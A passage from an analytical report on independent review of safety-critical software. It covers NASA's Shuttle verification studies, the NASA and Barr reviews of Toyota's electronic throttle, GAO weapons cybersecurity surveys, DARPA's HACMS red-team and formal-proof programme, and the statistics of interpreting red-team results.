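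In the last three years of the study, the contractor cost $3–3.5 million a year, or about 3% of the budget for developing and checking the software. NASA kept the cost down by concentrating the review on the most critical parts of a flight, such as ascent and descent, and in 1992 it cut the number of functions under review from 15 to six. The contractor mostly examined the developer's tests and rarely ran its own.

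### Why the results differ

Project size explains part of the difference. The satellite projects in Page's laboratory typically took about eight staff-years, so a separate team added a lot of meetings and paperwork for a small group of programmers. Page expected review to become worthwhile at 10–12 staff-years, or at five or six for flight software, where reliability matters more. The Shuttle's core software alone had 450,000 lines and stayed in use for decades. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Virginia Tech experiment was also small and had good results.

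Experience with the method probably mattered too. The laboratory was using independent review for the first time, and Page admitted that it had made many mistakes. The programmers already had poor relations with several other groups, including the people who wrote the requirements and those who scheduled computer time, and the reviewers became another adversary. The Shuttle contractor had more than a decade to learn how to work with the developers, and its staff worked in the same place as them.

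Reviews that start early should save more money, because an error in the requirements becomes more expensive to correct once programmers have built on it. Arthur and Nance cite estimates that a review saves 92–180% of its own cost if it starts with the requirements, but only 20–28% if it starts with coding. For a $1.5 million review, starting with the requirements would save about $1.4–2.7 million, and starting with coding would save $300,000–420,000.

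Reviewers can start early only if they have the early development documents. In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) studied 695 errors that reviewers found in software for updating the Shuttle's settings on launch day. For five components, the reviewers received the full set of documents as the work progressed, and they found 88% of the errors before coding. For the other four, some or all of the early documents were missing, and they found 25% before coding.

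The gap is large but unsurprising, since reviewers can't find errors in documents they don't have. The study supports giving reviewers documents early, but it doesn't show how much money this saves, because Neal and colleagues had no data on how serious the errors were or what they cost to fix. McCaugherty also worked for the company that carried out the review.

Knowing the subject also seems clearly useful to reviewers. Zelkowitz and Rus, in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, note the Shuttle reviewers' extensive expertise, which helped them judge how a proposed change would affect the rest of the system. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the disappointing results in Page's laboratory, because the reviewers there had about as much experience as the developers.

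The same laboratory had more success with independent testers in the 1990s. Waligora and Coon, in *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory*, studied nine projects in which people with operational experience took over all the functional testing. The cost of each new line of code fell by 23%. But the laboratory had also merged two overlapping rounds of testing into one and started it earlier. Either change could have saved money without more knowledgeable testers. At the time, the systems were too new to tell whether they worked as well in operation.

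Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Page counted the total cost of each project and the errors that remained in operation. Zelkowitz and Rus counted the issues that reviewers raised and the severe defects that remained in the software during flight, but could not determine how much money the reviews had saved. If Page had counted only requirements errors, the satellite reviews would have looked very successful.

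A count of issues can also produce an implausible estimate of savings. NASA claimed in 2006 that $19 million of independent review had saved it $1.6 billion, a return of 83 to 1. The essay *Rocket science and big money* shows how NASA got this figure. It weighted each issue by how much more it would have cost to fix later, up to 200 for an issue found in the requirements, then divided the total weight by the number of issues. NASA used no data on actual repair costs and assumed that nobody else would have noticed the issues until the software was in use. If it had assumed that the developers would catch each issue one phase later, the same method would have given a return of less than 3 to 1.

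Despite these differences, the research consistently shows that reviewers are good at finding problems in requirements. Page's reviewers greatly reduced requirements errors, though they achieved little else, and the Shuttle contractor found many requirements problems by reading the documents closely. The Virginia Tech reviewers caught ambiguous statements before programmers could build on them. The DeepMind reviewers read a different kind of document, but many of their objections were similar and concerned what the main claim meant and where it applied. There is much less evidence that reviewers find complex design errors, and Page saw no improvement in those.

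### How far the findings apply to learned components

An outside reviewer can read a driverless truck's requirements and ask, for example, whether its operational design domain includes heavy smoke. The NASA studies suggest that such questions are worth asking early, and machine learning does not make them less useful.

The findings are harder to apply to a learned component. The Shuttle reviewers could compare a requirement with the code meant to carry it out. Reviewers of a learned component have to examine the training data and test results instead, and judge whether the results will hold on real roads. The DeepMind reviewers also found the evidence weakest here. None of the NASA studies measured how well people make that judgement.

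The Shuttle software also changed slowly. Each release altered about 10% of the code on average and could take up to 28 months to build. NASA was so wary of introducing new errors that it put off harmless corrections for years. The reviewers could therefore reuse most of what they had learned from one release when they reviewed the next. Reviewers of a driving model might have to check much of it again after a company retrains it.

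Recent work on vehicles has focused on making reviews more systematic. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, presents a three-stage method and reports using it on safety cases from several developers. Assessors compare the developer's argument with safety cases that experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then judge the quality of the evidence. The comparison should help them notice missing claims, but if the reference case omits a hazard, assessors who rely on it may overlook that hazard too.

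Wagner's assessors work alongside the developers, so engineers can improve the safety case as they go. This fits the evidence for early review, but Koopman's warning about consultants would apply if the same assessors later gave the final verdict.

Wagner describes how to carry out reviews but does not measure how many dangerous faults they catch. Researchers could measure that fairly cheaply by planting known faults in a vehicle's safety case, such as a set of braking tests that leaves out wet roads, and giving copies to several outside teams and to the developer's own reviewers. If every team had the same time and documents, the number of planted faults each one found would show whether the outsiders did better. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the researchers should also include faults that developers discovered only after putting a vehicle on the road.

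## Reviewing one system in depth or surveying many

Skilled reviewers are scarce, so an army, regulator or manufacturer with many systems has to decide how to divide the reviewers' time. In a scoped single-system review, reviewers examine one named system to answer a stated question, within fixed limits on time and access. In a portfolio-wide survey, they ask the same questions about many systems, in less depth, to find common weaknesses and rank the risks.

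| | Scoped single-system review | Portfolio-wide survey |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can this truck's software open the throttle when nothing has called for power? | Which of our 40 vehicles rely on a single sensor, and which need a closer look? |
| Access | Source code, design documents, engineers and test vehicles | Questionnaires, interviews, existing test reports and perhaps a short test |
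| Time per system | Months | Hours to weeks |
| Output | Specific faults, and a judgement on one claim | Common weaknesses, and a ranking of systems |
| Decision it can support | Whether to release, repair or withdraw this system | Where to send reviewers next, and what to require of every developer |

Toyota's electronic throttle offers an unusually good comparison, because two teams reviewed the same software and a third group surveyed the wider field. The software was meant to follow a human driver's pedal, so the case is evidence about reviewing safety-critical software but not about evaluating autonomous driving.

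### NASA's review of the throttle

The throttle is the valve that lets air into an engine to control its power. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and a computer. Over the next few years, many Toyota owners complained that their cars had sped up on their own. NHTSA traced some cases to floor mats that trapped the pedal and others to pedals that stuck, and Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles. NHTSA attributed most of the remaining cases to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. When members of Congress questioned whether NHTSA could investigate electronics, the agency asked NASA for help.

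NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) examined only whether weaknesses in the electronic throttle could cause unintended acceleration, and whether they could realistically do so in ordinary use. It concentrated on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine.

The software work took place from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in offices that Toyota controlled. According to NASA's software appendix, Toyota supplied the computers and flew in specialists for a week or two at a time, and the software team sent Toyota more than 100 requests for information. The team used three programs that search source code for errors without running it. It also used a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the software, and built simulations that it compared with real cars. Other engineers directed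 electromagnetic interference at six cars whose owners had complained. Some of the engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

NASA identified two theoretical ways for the electronics to open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. In the first, two faults in the pedal sensors would together produce the same signals as a driver pressing the pedal. The team found one of these faults in a real car, where a hair-like growth of tin had connected two sensor outputs, but a second, very specific fault would also have been needed. In the second, the main processor's software would open the throttle and the system monitoring it would fail to detect this. NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path that would do this.

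The team concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints. It also warned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because nobody could analyse or test such complex software thoroughly enough to show that it had no errors. According to Toyota's figures, the company had tested the system for 35 million miles, but drivers reported unintended acceleration only about once in 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, the whole test programme would have had roughly a 1 in 40 chance of producing a single case.

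NASA did not evaluate Toyota's processes for managing hazards, and it treated faults in timing margins as beyond its scope. It could not observe the inside of the engine computer while the computer was running. It also did not investigate manufacturing, because no car reproduced the problem reliably.

NHTSA treated the result as settling the question. Its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) accurately reported that NHTSA and NASA had found no electronic cause of large throttle openings. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and announced that "the verdict is in", leaving out NASA's warning about what it had not proved.

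### The argument from warranty repairs

NASA argued against the double sensor fault partly by comparing repairs with complaints. Single faults should be much more common than double ones, and a single fault should usually set an error code that leads the owner to take the car to a dealer. If double faults were causing the acceleration, there should have been many more repairs than complaints. In the first 36,000 miles of the Camrys' use, NASA counted 305 relevant complaints and only 249 pedal repairs.

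The firm Safety Research & Strategies commissioned a critique from Quality Control Systems Corp., *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA’s Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011). It pointed out that if 57 fewer drivers had complained, the same 249 repairs would have counted as support for an electronic cause. Nobody knew what share of drivers complained, or what share of single faults led to a repair. The critique also found complaints that the agencies had classed under impaired braking even though the driver said the brakes had worked.

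The criticism of the rule is correct, but NASA's underlying point is stronger than the rule. If single faults were 100 times as common as double ones, 305 double faults would imply about 30,000 single ones, and 249 repairs would be surprisingly few even if most owners never visited a dealer. But the argument applies only to the pedal sensors. A software malfunction might leave no error code and no broken part, so repair records would provide almost no evidence of it.

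### What Barr's team found in the same software

Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines, reviewed Toyota's code as an expert for people suing the company. He and three colleagues started from NASA's report and had access to the code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for a 2013 trial in Oklahoma, Barr called the code defective and said it could cause unintended acceleration.

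The Camry's engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks, side by side. One of them, which Barr called Task X, worked out how far the throttle should open, and another moved the throttle's motor. Barr described a failure in four steps:

1. An error changes a value in the computer's memory. The cause could be a software bug or an electrical disturbance that flips a single bit.
2. If the value belongs to the system that schedules the tasks, Task X can stop running.
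3. The motor task keeps obeying the last throttle command, so the car no longer responds to the accelerator pedal.
4. The main safeguards do not step in, because Toyota had put all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA described inside Task X.

In a vehicle test with Task X stopped, a car accelerated from a set speed of 68 mph to more than 90 mph, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds. The test shows what happens after Task X stops, but not how often it stops on the road.

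NASA had looked for this kind of failure, in which a single memory error leads to unintended acceleration, and had found no place in the code where it could happen. Barr says this was because NASA had relied on false premises.

| Subject | What NASA believed, according to Barr | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor's memory | It could detect and correct flipped bits | It had no such protection |
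| Critical values | The software always kept a second copy to check against | It kept no second copy of the throttle command or of the scheduler's data |
| The stack, a memory area for temporary data | At most 41% full | Up to 94% full, before counting functions that call themselves |
| Monitor chip, the last line of defence | NASA did not receive its source code | It could not detect every failure of the main processor |

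NASA's report supports Barr on the first two rows, since it lists error-correcting memory and duplicate copies of critical values among the car's protections. It also describes the team's access to the design and source code as unrestricted, which is hard to reconcile with the missing program for the monitor chip. Barr quoted testimony that Toyota itself did not receive that program from its supplier. A reviewer who relies on the developer's account of the hardware can miss the problem even after reading all the code.

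Barr also examined Toyota's software development process, which was outside the scope of NASA's review. He reported inadequate code reviews and no system for tracking bugs. In comments the Center for Auto Safety published as *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he wrote that his team had found what NASA looked for but could not find.

### The replies to Barr

Toyota's main technical reply was that pressing the brake would always close a frozen throttle, so the death of a task could not cause runaway acceleration if the driver braked properly. *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2013) records this argument but does not rule on it. Barr accepted that a change in braking could trigger a safeguard. But he said that a driver who was already braking when Task X died would have to lift their foot completely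 off the brake before the safeguard acted, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

Barr also admitted that he could not be certain which defect caused the Oklahoma crash, because restarting the car had erased the evidence. He reached his conclusion partly by elimination. A witness had described an alert driver using the brakes, the photographs showed no trapped pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. This is a reasonable way to argue about one crash, but it depends heavily on how well the investigators ruled out other causes.

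In a separate federal case, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Judge James Selna (2013) let the design-defect claim proceed but dismissed the manufacturing-defect and negligence claims. He noted that no single expert had shown that an identified defect caused the crash, but the law did not require this. He had earlier excluded Barr's report on another bug because it was late, without assessing its merits. Barr said the bug could open the throttle almost fully even in a stationary car, but the plaintiffs' experts had found it after the deadline for their first reports. Koopman, who sets strict conditions for reviewers' independence, was also an expert for the plaintiffs in that case.

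The Oklahoma jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict (Toyota, 2013), but it settled the case (*Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). Toyota had won three earlier jury trials, but none had involved the software defect that Barr described. Lawyers around the country began studying his evidence for their own cases.

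NHTSA's position also has support from its investigation of 58 Camry crashes in which somebody had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. The agency set aside cases with unusable recordings or different circumstances, and attributed one of the remaining 40 crashes to a floor mat and 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39, the car's data recorder showed no braking. This is good evidence that most such crashes were driver error, but not that all of them were. Even if the 39 had been a random sample, finding no software failures among them would be compatible with software causing up to about 7% of such crashes.

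NASA and Barr disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because their reviews informed different decisions. NHTSA can order a recall only if it shows that a defect has caused, or is likely to cause, a substantial number of failures. An Oklahoma jury had to decide only what probably happened in one crash. The software quite possibly had dangerous weaknesses that caused very few of the complaints, and neither review gives a failure rate that would settle this.

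Barr's longer review seems to have found important gaps in the safeguards that a four-month review missed, but the extra time may not be the only reason. Barr also had the monitor chip's code and could build on NASA's report, and his clients stood to gain if he found a defect.

### The National Research Council's survey

NHTSA also commissioned a broader study from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. For *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 16-member committee visited manufacturers and examined electronics across the industry and how NHTSA regulates them. The committee compared NHTSA with the aviation regulator, which oversees design checks much more closely.

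The National Research Council's *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, a chapter of the study, explains that the committee's task was to review NHTSA's investigations, not to look for other causes of unintended acceleration. The committee relied on those investigations and on NASA's work to judge that NHTSA had been justified in closing its inquiry, so any mistake in what NASA had been told would have carried over into that judgment. The committee did notice that the Camry's software tasks all shared one large area of memory, which had forced NASA's analysts to inspect some of the code by hand.

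The survey was more useful for assessing NHTSA's ability to oversee electronic safety, which neither code review had examined. The committee found it "troubling" that NHTSA could not answer questions about electronic safety convincingly without NASA's help, especially as electronic throttles were simple compared with the systems manufacturers were developing. It recommended a standing panel of technical advisers, a review of what NHTSA's defect investigators would need, data recorders in all new vehicles, and a long-term strategy. It also acknowledged that it could not know whether every manufacturer followed the good practices it had seen on its visits.

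| | NASA | Barr's team | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the throttle's electronics realistically cause the reported acceleration? | Was the software defective, and did it probably cause a particular crash? | Can NHTSA oversee increasingly electronic cars? |
| What it examined | Code, engineers, documents, simulators and six owners' cars | Code for several models, including the monitor chip, with vehicle tests | Manufacturers' practices, NHTSA's records and NASA's report |
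| Main omission | Toyota's safety processes and the monitor chip's code | How often the failure happens on the road | Its own search of the code for defects |
| Conclusion | Electronics not a likely cause, but not ruled out | Software defective, and probably the cause | Closing the inquiry was justified, but NHTSA needed more expertise |
| Use | Support for closing the inquiry | Evidence in lawsuits | Advice on regulation |

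### A survey of weapons' cybersecurity

Surveys can also draw on existing tests. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed reports from the Pentagon's own cybersecurity tests of selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials. The study covered weapons in general, most of them with human operators.

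The GAO found that testers had routinely discovered serious weaknesses in weapons under development, often with simple tools. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control within a day. In another, the testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or open-source software whose default passwords nobody had changed. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Some officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic.

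A review of one weapon could have found a default password, but only a survey could have shown that the same mistake kept appearing in different programmes, which is a reason to change the rules for all of them. The GAO withheld the weapons' names and the details of their weaknesses for security reasons, so an outside reader cannot use the study to judge any particular weapon.

The sample was not random, and the GAO warned that the known weaknesses were probably a small part of the total. The Pentagon had not tested every programme, and tests typically lasted days or weeks, while a determined enemy could spend months or years. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance, but three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. That omission is one likely reason for the common weakness found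 in the first study.

### How NASA chooses what to review

NASA uses something like a survey to decide where to send its independent verification and validation teams. It assesses projects by how much harm a software failure could do and how likely errors are, given factors such as complexity. It then concentrates on the parts of each project where both are high, much as it did with the Space Shuttle's software.

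A ranking of this kind depends on including every system. NASA's Inspector General found that the agency had not assessed all the projects eligible for independent review. A project can then go without reviewers because NASA judged its risk to be low or because nobody assessed it, and outsiders cannot tell which. An organisation should therefore publish, or at least keep, a list of the systems it has not assessed. For a company with driverless trucks, that list might include a small program for loading maps into the vehicles that nobody had considered safety-critical.

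### Dividing 24 reviewer-months among 12 systems

An invented example shows what the choice costs. An army has 12 autonomous vehicles of different designs, and each has one serious fault. If reviewers spend *t* months on a vehicle, they find its fault with this probability:

P(found) = 1 − exp(−*t*/6)

The formula assumes diminishing returns, because reviewers find the easy faults first. The army can pay for 24 reviewer-months. If it spends all of them on one vehicle, the probability of finding that vehicle's fault is 1 − exp(−4), or about 98%. If it spends two months on each of the 12 vehicles, the probability of finding each vehicle's fault is about 28%, but the reviewers find an average of 3.4 faults overall.

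The survey finds more faults because the early months of a review are more likely to find one than the later months. The first month on a new vehicle has a 15% chance of finding the fault, while the twenty-fourth adds only about 0.3 percentage points. But the survey doesn't clear any vehicle for use, because each one still has a 72% chance of keeping its fault after the review. A commander who has to choose one for tomorrow's convoy learns little from a clean result.

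Both plans have a 98% chance of finding at least one fault, but only the survey can find more than one. An official who only wants to prove that the fleet has a problem could choose either.

The result depends heavily on how long reviewers need to learn a system. If they spend the first month on each vehicle learning how it works, reviewers doing the survey have only one useful month per vehicle and find 1.8 faults on average. If learning takes two months, they find none. The single review's chance of success barely falls, to 97%, because 22 useful months remain. NASA's software team needed daily meetings, translators and visiting specialists to understand one car's engine computer, so a two-month survey that tries to cover source code would probably waste money. Surveys work better for questions that reviewers can answer quickly, such as whether a vehicle has any way to stop if its main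 computer fails.

The choice also depends on how much harm a fault in each vehicle would do. Suppose one vehicle carries troops and the other 11 carry water. With these numbers, the army does better to review only the troop carrier if a fault in it would do more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a fault in a water carrier.

### When systems share components

The example treats the 12 faults as separate, but real vehicles often share parts. If all 12 vehicles use the same software to detect obstacles, a fault in it affects them all, and reviewing that software in one vehicle can protect the whole fleet. In the example, 24 months of reviewing the shared software would give a 98% chance of finding a fault that threatened all 12 vehicles.

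A survey that treats the vehicles separately may do much worse. If 12 teams each spend two months on the same software and all start with the same easy checks, they mostly repeat one another's work, and the chance of finding the fault may stay close to 28%. The teams can avoid this duplication by sharing their findings and dividing up the code.

But someone first has to discover that the vehicles share the software. A simple survey can reveal this if each developer lists its components, versions and suppliers. Such a list should include the monitor chip in the Camry, for example. Barr reported that the 2005–2009 four-cylinder Camry and some other models used versions of this chip, and that nobody had independently reviewed its software before his team did. Toyota did not have the source code, so a survey limited to what Toyota had reviewed could easily have missed it.

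A shared component can behave differently in each vehicle. Obstacle-detection software that works well on a truck may fail on a small robot whose camera is much closer to the ground. Reviewers therefore need to check how each developer has installed the component, as well as the component itself.

### Surveying first and going deep second

An organisation can combine the two methods by surveying all its systems briefly and then reviewing a few at length. The table continues the example on the assumption that a fault in the troop carrier would do ten times as much harm as a fault in any other vehicle. With a water carrier's fault counted as one unit of harm, the 12 faults total 21 units.

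| Plan for 24 months | Average faults found | Average units of harm found |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 months on the troop carrier | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Two months on each vehicle | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| One month on each vehicle, then 12 more on the troop carrier | 2.6 | 10.5 |

The combined plan finds fewer faults than the even survey but more of the harm. It is only slightly better than going straight to the troop carrier, so an army that already knows which vehicle matters most gains little from surveying first. Surveying first is much more valuable when the army doesn't know, because a single long review of a vehicle picked at random would find only 1.7 units of harm on average.

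A survey helps reviewers choose which vehicles to examine in depth only if they rank the vehicles well. They should consider how much harm a failure could do, who could intervene, which components other vehicles share and how good the existing evidence is. The number of faults found in the first month is a poor guide by itself, because a vehicle with many reported faults may just have clearer documents or more candid engineers. The organisation should also send reviewers to one or two low-ranked vehicles chosen at random, to check whether the ranking missed serious faults.

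The long review then needs a precise question based on what the survey found. For the troop carrier, the reviewers might ask whether one computer failure could disable both the brakes and the program that monitors them. They should check the developer's answers about the hardware by measurement where they can, since Barr's account suggests that NASA's team went wrong by accepting some of Toyota's answers.

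## What it means when attackers find nothing

NASA's engineers and Barr's team read much of the same Toyota code and reached different conclusions. The strongest sceptics in this debate would expect that, since they argue that a review is an expert's opinion and that two competent reviewers can disagree without either making an obvious mistake. An attack gives a clearer answer, but only about the faults it exposes. If the attackers find nothing, the truck may be secure, or they may have run out of time or ideas.

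The sceptics would rely instead on mathematical proof and measured performance on the road. A proof can cover every input a program could receive, including those nobody would think to test. A long enough driving record shows how often a vehicle causes harm, which a reviewer can't learn from a design document.

Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, said in 2017 that his team had proved its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). Ray Richards, a DARPA programme manager, later told Air Force Magazine that testing becomes slower and less effective as software grows more complex.

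Both men were talking about High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme is a good test of the sceptical view because DARPA paid some researchers to prove properties of vehicle software and others to attack the result.

### How HACMS rebuilt two aircraft

HACMS covered ground vehicles as well as aircraft, but the best-documented work concerns a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. DARPA assumed that attackers were remote and knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once.

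The red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. While the quadcopter was flying, the attackers told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers broke into the Little Bird helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving other companies' software. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attackers could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

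The researchers rebuilt the critical software with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program has stated properties. They used the most demanding kind of proof for seL4, a small operating-system core that controls which memory and devices each program can use. The proof shows that seL4's code meets its specification in every case, provided the assumptions hold. Writing the 10,000 lines of code took two person-years, and proving them correct took another 11. At that rate, a proof for the 280,000 lines that NASA examined in the Camry would take about 300 person-years.

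Most of the rebuilt software had weaker guarantees. Engineers wrote much of it in Ivory, a programming language that rules out memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. Attackers often exploit these errors to run their own code. But a program written in Ivory can still do the wrong thing.

The researchers did not need to prove everything, because they used seL4 to keep critical and non-critical software apart. On the quadcopter, the argument that a hijacked camera could not send flight commands went roughly as follows:

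1. Programs can communicate only through channels that the designers have declared, because seL4 blocks all others.
2. Only one program has a channel that leads to the flight computer.
3. That program passes on a command only if it carries valid authentication.
4. The camera software has no authentication key and no access to the memory that holds it.
5. An attacker who controls the camera software therefore cannot command the aircraft.

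The work ran in three phases of 18 months, and the red team attacked again at the end of each.

| Stage | What the engineers had rebuilt | What the attackers could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | The vehicles, documents and source code | They took control of both aircraft |
| Phase 1 | Most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines | Wireless attacks on the quadcopter, with all documents and code | They did not break in during six weeks |
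| Phase 2 | More of the quadcopter, and part of the Little Bird's mission computer | Wireless attacks, then full control of the partition that ran the camera | They destroyed the camera software but could not get out of its partition |
| Phase 3 | All of the quadcopter's critical software and most of the Little Bird's | Attacks from non-critical parts on board, including planted camera software and an infected maintenance device | They could not take the Little Bird outside its permitted area |

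The Little Bird's final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017). The helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. Planted camera software tried to reroute it into simulated forbidden airspace, while a virus from the maintenance device tried to spread through the mission computer. The helicopter completed its flight safely.

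Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, with help from the researchers. This matters because few companies employ specialists in mathematical proof. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher compares the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, because engineers can replace the critical parts and keep the rest.

### What the red team did find

Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, goes further and says the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Draper Laboratory led the red team, and its final report, *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), praises the vehicles as unusually resilient but says that vulnerabilities remained when the programme ended.

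One aircraft could cross its geofence, an electronic boundary it was supposed to stay inside. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Draper attributed both problems to specifications that did not match what people wanted from the vehicles. A proof shows only that software meets its specification, so it can succeed even when the specification is wrong.

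Communications were a bigger weakness. The red team found counterparts in the final vehicles to nearly every critical communications flaw in the originals. DARPA had decided early on to leave much of communications security out of the programme, and the researchers never claimed to have proved their encryption secure. Draper also warned that non-expert engineers could misunderstand what the tools proved and overestimate their protection.

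These findings do not contradict the proofs. In the final components that the researchers had verified, Draper found no memory corruption, no arithmetic faults and no failures of the barriers between programs. But an attacker can also crash a vehicle by exploiting a flaw in its specification or its radio.

The clean results also came partly from earlier attacks that had found vulnerabilities. Draper's team worked with the developers throughout the programme and uncovered many further vulnerabilities, which the developers then removed. In one case, analysts preparing a mathematical model of the new communications software noticed that attackers could record a genuine command to an early version and send it again later. The analysts then showed that their tools could find the same flaw.

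### What the proofs left out

Some threats lay outside HACMS because proof could do little about them, and others because the programme had to stop somewhere.

| Excluded threat | Reason | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming, or flooding the receiver with messages | Nobody can keep attackers off the radio spectrum | The operator loses contact, and the aircraft follows its plan for a lost link |
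| An authorised operator who misuses the controls, or an attacker who steals that operator's identity | A military operator may have a good reason to give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft | The aircraft obeys |
| Faulty hardware | DARPA assumed correct hardware to limit the work | A chip that behaves unexpectedly could invalidate a proof |
| Broken encryption | The researchers assumed that attackers could not guess the keys | An attacker's command looks genuine |
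| Timing leaks | The proofs for seL4 do not cover them | One program learns another's secrets from how long operations take |

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved a whole vehicle secure. They had proofs about seL4 and some of the connections between programs, but they used an informal argument to get from these to the claim that the aircraft was secure. The Little Bird's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system without such a proof and relied on the mission computer to shield it from outside contact.

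None of this covers learned perception, which a driverless truck needs to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. The quadcopter's vision software looked for objects of a chosen colour and ran in the unproved partition. The quadcopter could fly without it, so the attackers could destroy it without endangering the flight. But a truck depends on its perception software to drive. Even if its engineers proved that a hijacked camera program could not rewrite the braking software, the program could still report an empty road when somebody was standing in it.

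Proving that the perception software is correct would require a specification. An engineer can write down exactly which messages the flight computer may accept, but nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers can prove narrower properties of a learned model, for example that its answer stays the same if the image gets slightly brighter, but such a proof doesn't show that the answer was right. Vehicles whose conventional software is sound therefore still need testing by attack programmes such as SABER.

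### Thirty attacks without a success

Suppose a red team attacks a driverless truck 30 times and fails every time. If each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

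The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 9.5%. This is not very reassuring, because at that rate, if 20 thieves each attacked one truck, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. The team would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

Even the 9.5% limit depends on two assumptions that rarely hold for a red team. The attacks must resemble a random sample of what real attackers would try, and they must be independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Draper describes a cycle in which the attackers use what they learn from each attempt to design another. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it breaks the assumption of independence.

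The 9.5% figure can then be wrong in either direction, and the number of attacks alone doesn't show which. If the 30 attacks were small variations on three ideas, the team may have only three independent results, and the limit would rise to 63%. But a team that has spent six weeks learning how the truck works may make much better attacks than a typical thief, in which case its failure is more reassuring than 30 failed attacks by a typical thief would be.

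The formula works better when the team repeats one attack under fresh conditions. If a printed patch fails to stop the truck in any of 40 planned runs, the team can be 95% confident that this patch works less than about 7% of the time in those conditions, though a different patch might work every time.

Air Force Magazine reported that nobody managed to take over the HACMS quadcopter in DARPA's open challenge at DEF CON, a hacking convention. This is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried seriously and how many hours they spent.

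### The chance that a flaw remains

Instead of estimating a success rate, a company can ask how likely it is that the truck has a serious flaw that the red team missed. The answer depends on how likely the flaw was before the attack, and on how likely the team was to find it. If *q* is the prior probability of a flaw and *d* is the probability that the team would detect it, then:

P(flaw, given that the team found nothing) = *q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

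Suppose 30% of truck designs like this one have a serious flaw. The table shows the results of attacks on 1,000 such designs by a strong team and a weak one.

| | Team that finds the flaw 70% of the time | Team that finds the flaw 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designs with a flaw | 300 | 300 |
| Flaws found | 210 | 90 |
| Flaws missed | 90 | 210 |
| Designs without a flaw | 700 | 700 |
| Designs with a clean result | 790 | 910 |
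| Share of clean results that hide a flaw | 90/790 = 11% | 210/910 = 23% |

The strong team's clean result cuts the risk of a flaw from 30% to 11%, while the weak team's cuts it only to 23%. Both teams would report that they had found nothing, so a reader who doesn't know how good the team was can't tell these results apart.

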